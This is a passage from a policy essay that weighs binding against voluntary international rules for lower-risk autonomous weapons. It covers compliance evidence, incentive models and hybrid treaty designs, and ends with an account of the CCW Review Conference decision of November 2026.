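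Support fell sharply in 2026. The Seoul text was more specific than its predecessor and had about as many supporters, so greater specificity does not necessarily reduce support. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 is at least as likely as specificity to explain the American absence. Whatever their reasons, governments could decline the new text without having to withdraw from anything.

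None of these measures has an inspectorate or a complaints procedure, and no independent body appears to have checked systematically whether the states that endorsed them have complied. Calling them failures would be premature, since a defence ministry may well have changed its testing rules in response, and outsiders would have no good way to find out.

### Why the comparisons prove less than they seem to

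States choose which agreements to join, and they tend to choose those they already meant to keep. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 60 of 100 states are keen on transparency and report their arms transfers in 80% of years, while the other 40 are reluctant and report in 10%. A new treaty makes reporting compulsory but changes nobody's behaviour. If 50 keen states and ten reluctant ones join, the expected rates are:

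members: (50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 60 = 68%

non-members: (10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1) / 40 = 28%

The treaty appears to raise reporting by about 40 percentage points, although it has had no effect at all.

Political scientists have argued about this problem using data on currency rules. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted a binding International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the apparent effect came from differences between the countries that accepted the rule and those that did not. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found that the commitment had an effect.

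That result suggests that binding rules can change behaviour, but it may not apply to weapons. Traders soon notice when a government blocks payments, but hardly anyone outside a navy would notice a change to a gun's engagement limit.

Reporting rates can also make binding rules look less effective than they are. Of the 41 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty that had not reported for 2024 by October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett classify 26 as least developed countries, small island states or both. Some of these governments may have few staff to prepare reports and few transfers to report. Their missing reports lower the treaty's reporting rate but don't necessarily mean that they broke its rules on the arms trade.

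A better test would compare the same state's conduct before and after it accepted a duty, but even that can be hard to interpret. The United Kingdom was legally bound for years to report its imports of major weapons under the Arms Trade Treaty before it first did so, in its report for 2022. The duty alone cannot explain the timing, but the United Kingdom might never have started reporting these imports without it.

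Binding rules do seem more awkward to leave than voluntary ones. The five states that left the Mine Ban Convention had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons, and other parties could object publicly while the five were still bound. The United States had no such procedure to follow in A Coruña. But notice and criticism did not keep the five states in the convention, and they do not help detect a state that stays in and secretly breaks the rules.

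Detecting that requires evidence from the weapons themselves. To check compliance with Amended Protocol II, deminers could count how many scattered mines still work after 120 days, if they know roughly how many an army scattered and when. One such count would be better evidence of whether the mines meet the standard than all 68 reports that governments filed in 2025.

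## Whether lower-risk weapons need binding rules

The dispute over the lower tiers is about whether a state that skips a recommended test or keeps no log should be breaking international law. Hardly anyone claims that low-risk weapons should be exempt from the law altogether. The dispute depends mostly on argument, because nobody can count faulty autonomous weapons the way deminers can count live mines, and the record of older agreements doesn't clearly favour either side.

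### Why many states want binding rules

Supporters of binding rules expect states to rate their own weapons leniently. If the rules for the low tier are voluntary, a low rating frees the owner from every new duty except clear human control, so officials who are unsure between two tiers have a good reason to pick the lower one. A treaty alone would not prevent this, because a navy can underrate a gun's risk as easily under a binding rule as under a code of practice. Someone else would have to check the rating, or at least be able to read the reasons for it. States do have some motive to rate risks honestly, because their weapons can kill their own or allied forces, as when Patriot batteries killed an American pilot and two British airmen. That motive is weaker when the people in danger are foreign civilians, such as fishermen.

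Weapons also move between tiers when their software, targets or surroundings change. If nothing in the low tier is compulsory, no one is required to check whether a weapon still belongs there. States have not agreed that weapons reviews already deal with important changes, as defenders of voluntary practice can argue. A week after the experts adopted the 2026 elements, the United States said they needed more time to work out when and how to review modified systems, and France pointed to the same gap, according to the United Nations transcript. This is a good argument for a binding duty to reassess a weapon after certain changes, but it does not show that every test must also be compulsory.

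Another premise is that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage if its rivals decline it. Suppose two rival navies consider requiring a second sensor to confirm each target before an automatic gun fires. The requirement would prevent accidents, a benefit of 1 in invented units to each navy that adopts it. But waiting for confirmation makes a ship easier to hit, so a navy that adopts the requirement alone loses 3 in military advantage and its rival gains 3. The table shows the result for one of the navies.

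| | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navy adopts | 1 | −2 |
| Navy declines | 3 | 0 |

The navy does better by declining, whatever its rival does. So both navies decline and get 0, although both would prefer 1. A treaty changes this only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. If other states detect only one breach in ten, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed 20. That is a large penalty to expect for breaking a rule about settings that outsiders can't see.

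Many measures for lower-risk weapons don't put a state at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. Keeping a log of engagements gives a rival no advantage, so a navy that values the log benefits from keeping one whatever its rival does. A recommendation may be enough for such measures, provided the navy has the money and is willing to make the effort.

The argument from accountability applies better to logs. After a wrongful strike, it is hard to prove that a commander expected excessive civilian harm. If navies had a legal duty to keep logs, the victims' government could instead prove a breach by showing that the navy kept none, which is easy. Opponents of new rules can fairly reply that states are already responsible for their forces' violations of IHL, but that responsibility is of little use if the evidence needed to prove a violation never existed.

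### The case for voluntary practice

Russia mainly argues that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies in full. Weapons in a voluntary tier would still be subject to it, so a navy that ignored every best practice would still be forbidden to attack civilians. But IHL mostly governs attacks, while engineers test a weapon and crews train on it months or years earlier. IHL also does not specify how many trials are enough.

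A weak voluntary code could do harm if a state cited it as proof that it had taken every feasible precaution. Panama tried to prevent this use of the 2026 elements. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the elements are not binding and that nobody can interpret them in a way that conflicts with existing obligations.

A more practical argument is that the major military powers will not join anything stricter. CCW protocols bind only the states that join them. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, uses this limit to defend Japan's preference for effective rules over legally binding ones. A protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

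This objection is serious for a rule that makes ships easier to hit, but weak for a rule about logs, which would place little burden on Japan even if no neighbour followed it. Major powers have also accepted binding limits before. The United States, Russia and China joined the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026. However, that protocol banned a weapon before anybody had used it in war, so states gave up much less by joining than they would by restricting guns already in service.

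The United States argues that voluntary guidance can keep up with technology. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it said that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and apply the changes without waiting for ratification. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it, and Protocol V took three years to do so. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some could follow the old version for years.

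Yet the American timetable was the slowest proposed. 日本時事新聞 reports that the United States wanted a first version of a voluntary text by the end of 2029, while seven states that favour a treaty wanted a draft protocol in 2027. A voluntary text might be easier to update, but under these plans it would not have been ready sooner.

The last premise is that strict requirements for defensive systems could lead to deaths. The United States' statement to the experts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), presented the use of new technology for humanitarian benefit as one of the main challenges. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the US government feared that a treaty would hinder life-saving uses in the countries that actually complied.

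Extra precautions on a low-risk weapon can prevent only a little harm, so even a short delay may do more harm than they prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interceptor would save six lives a year at a base under attack, and a new rule requires six more months of tests before the army may use it. The delay would lead to three deaths. If the tests prevent one civilian death every 50 years, they would save an average of 0.2 lives over a ten-year service life.

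An army would lose the same three lives because of the six months of tests whether it ran them under a binding rule or a voluntary guideline. A binding rule is worse mainly because the army could not lawfully skip the tests in an emergency. States could largely solve that with a waiver like the one in the Pentagon's directive.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and political scientist Duncan Snidal describe rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines the required conduct. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or develop it further. Hard law scores high on all three, and law becomes softer as states weaken any of them.

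The dimensions vary separately, as a few arms measures show.

| Measure | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | High | High, with international inspectors |
| Detectability standard for anti-personnel mines | High | High | Low |
| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | High | Low | Low |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Low | High | Low |
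| The 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons | Low | Low | Low |

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement between exporters, who agree to be especially reluctant to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Exporting one doesn't break a treaty, but the figures make clear which missiles are covered. By contrast, the duty to review weapons is binding, but each state chooses its own method.

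Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more credible and reduces later disputes over what they mean. It also takes longer to negotiate and requires states to give up more of their independence, which they guard most closely in matters of security. Soft law suits situations where states are still unsure how a rule would affect them, because they can learn before committing themselves. It can, but need not, be a step towards hard law.

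In these terms, the Ploughshares requirement of clear human control is high in obligation and low in precision, with no delegation. The public argument in Geneva is mostly about obligation, but several of the premises above concern precision or delegation. Lenient ratings call for delegation, since a stricter duty is of limited use if the owner is the only judge of it. The worry about changing technology concerns precision, because a rule requiring adequate testing stays relevant much longer than one requiring 300 trials.

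### Designs between a treaty and a code

States could therefore make some parts of a rule binding and leave others voluntary. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument, but it told the September preparatory meeting that it was open to combining legally binding elements with politically binding ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Politically binding commitments are public promises by governments that create no legal duty.

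In a hypothetical example, a frigate automatically launches a small underwater interceptor when its sonar detects a torpedo. The interceptor may engage only objects deeper than ten metres and faster than 35 knots, and it switches itself off after two minutes. It could kill the crew of a small submarine, but the navy rates it low-risk because hardly anything civilian moves that fast under water. Three years later, engineers remove the depth limit so that the interceptor can also stop explosive drone boats, which means it might now hit a speedboat or a fast ferry.

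Under one design, a treaty would require states to classify their weapons and keep records, but leave technical details, such as the number of trials, to voluntary guidance. The navy would have to record why it rated the interceptor low-risk, which limits the rating depends on and who is responsible for those limits. When the engineers removed the depth limit, the rating would lapse, and the navy would have to classify the weapon again before using it. A careless navy could still run three trials, judge them sufficient and record them accurately without breaking any rule, though an investigator could later see from the records how little testing it had done.

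A "comply or explain" rule would put more pressure on that navy. Since the 1990s, such a rule has required listed British companies to follow a code of corporate governance or explain publicly why they don't. Suppose the guidance recommends 300 trials in each type of water where a navy will use the weapon. 300 trials without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. If the navy had tested only in deep water, it could explain that it will not use the interceptor anywhere else. That explanation would no longer hold if the navy began using the interceptor to chase boats near the coast.

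Explanations can become a formality. In a 2010 study of large British companies, Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found that many gave standard, uninformative reasons for departing from the code, and some gave none. An honest explanation from a navy could also reveal a weakness to its enemies, so it might have to go to a confidential reviewer rather than the public.

A treaty with amendable annexes would make the numbers binding too, but easier to change. The main text would require limits on every interceptor, and an annex would set the figures for each tier, such as a minimum depth of ten metres for low-risk interceptors. Removing the depth limit would move the weapon into a stricter tier, regardless of the navy's own view of the risk. If tourist submarines became fast enough to resemble torpedoes, the parties could raise the speed threshold without renegotiating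 the treaty.

Under the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. States that insist on consensus in the CCW would probably also insist on it for changes to an annex. One objector could then keep an outdated figure in force, which would be worse than outdated guidance because nobody could lawfully ignore the figure.

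States could also adopt rules that are voluntary at first and become binding on a fixed date, say after five years. The CCW's mine protocol similarly allowed states to postpone complying with some technical standards for up to nine years. During the five years, the navy might discover that the recommended practice torpedoes are too slow for a useful test and get the standard corrected. But the engineers would remove the depth limit in the third year, so the navy could use the interceptor against boats for two years before any of the new rules became binding.

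The effect of a fixed date would depend heavily on what happens by default when it arrives. If the rules become binding unless every party agrees to postpone them, one cautious state can hold the others to the date. But if every party must first confirm the rules, one reluctant state can keep them voluntary forever. Reluctant states would foresee this and presumably accept only the second version.

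For this interceptor, the duty to classify and keep records seems the best trade-off, because it catches the dangerous change and mainly adds paperwork for the navy. An annex would protect ferry passengers better if states could agree on the figures, but the experts have so far avoided figures altogether.

### "Must" and "should" in the 2026 elements

The 2026 elements also mix stronger and weaker provisions, but not according to risk. In a treaty, "shall" normally marks a duty and "should" a recommendation. The experts had trouble with both words, and "must" apparently avoided the problem because it can describe an existing duty without creating one.

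Turkey listed six paragraphs that use "must" (31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42), though its list was incomplete. Paragraph 37 concerns weapons reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, another delegate had described paragraphs 31 to 33 of a draft as prohibitions, so at least some of the six probably restate bans that already apply.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey limited each "must" to a state's own obligations and did not accept that these paragraphs reflect settled customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have signed. It called the elements a "technical reference" and said they should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

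On this reading, the sentence's effect depends on which state owns the torpedo interceptor. A party to Additional Protocol I must review the weapon because the protocol requires it. Turkey is not a party, so for Turkey the sentence might add nothing. The chair agreed to record Turkey's interpretation, but other states may not share it. Still, Turkey is probably right that the legal force of each "must" has to come from another source, because a non-binding text can't create a duty by using a strong verb.

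The United Nations transcript shows that the United States wanted the text to state existing law accurately and identify which provisions are not law. This distinction would help military lawyers, who need to know which steps they may lawfully skip, but it could also encourage commanders to treat every provision not identified as law as optional.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argues that provisions on preventing harm should carry no less weight than the rest of the text. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the experts, goes further and says a binding instrument should make all such provisions legal requirements. Neither statement exempts low-risk weapons, so the voluntary tier in the Ploughshares scheme would practically disappear.

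Whether a measure is binding depends on its verb as well as on whether the text is a treaty. If states turned the elements into a protocol without changing the wording, a measure introduced by "should" would remain a recommendation, even for states that ratified it. A treaty could therefore change very little for the lower tiers.

### The decision of November 2026

In March 2026 the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for agreeing a binding instrument, according to ThePrint. But support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

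On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Because the committee decides by majority, the five opponents could not block the resolution, though they could still block negotiations in the CCW.

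The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Peru's ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. They said states should settle the remaining issues in negotiations instead of repeating the discussions. Russia had said in September that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and Jurist reports that it raised procedural objections at the conference. France could accept a negotiating mandate but was willing to look for one that everyone would support.

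The table compares three proposals with the result, as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
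| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The conference ended on the night of 20 to 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and its decision does not contain the word "negotiate". It endorsed the 2026 elements and told the experts to turn them into an instrument by consensus. The experts are to consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify or develop it further. They are also to recommend a legal form in their report, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

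Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The experts now have a more definite task, since their previous mandate covered only the elements of a possible instrument. But the states that wanted a treaty got neither the form nor the meeting time they asked for.

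Counts of support differ partly because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's tally halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign's figure of 130 supporters worldwide and its estimate of about a dozen opponents. The 163 votes in October were for negotiating an instrument, not necessarily for a treaty.

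None of these counts shows how many states want binding rules specifically for low-risk weapons. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot understand, predict or control. The ICRC (2026) likewise emphasised its proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit others to targets that are military by nature. That limit would cover lower-risk weapons, but states might give up binding rules for weapons such as a ship's gun to secure the bans.

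Some states that resist or hesitate over a treaty are proposing voluntary practice for every risk tier. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply IHL to autonomous weapons, and said this transparency measure would be useful in its own right. India wanted the expert group to become a forum for states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements and to share best practices. In the United Nations transcript, neither government proposed making participation mandatory.

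Supporters of a treaty could try to get around the consensus rule. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate by August would make a bare majority. But states have so far adopted the CCW's protocols by consensus, and opponents could refuse to join whatever the conference produced. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because it thinks competing forums would deepen the divisions.

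The experts meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027. Because they also adopt their report by consensus, any single state can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 or for a voluntary text. The parties could then have a finished instrument without agreeing on whether it binds them.
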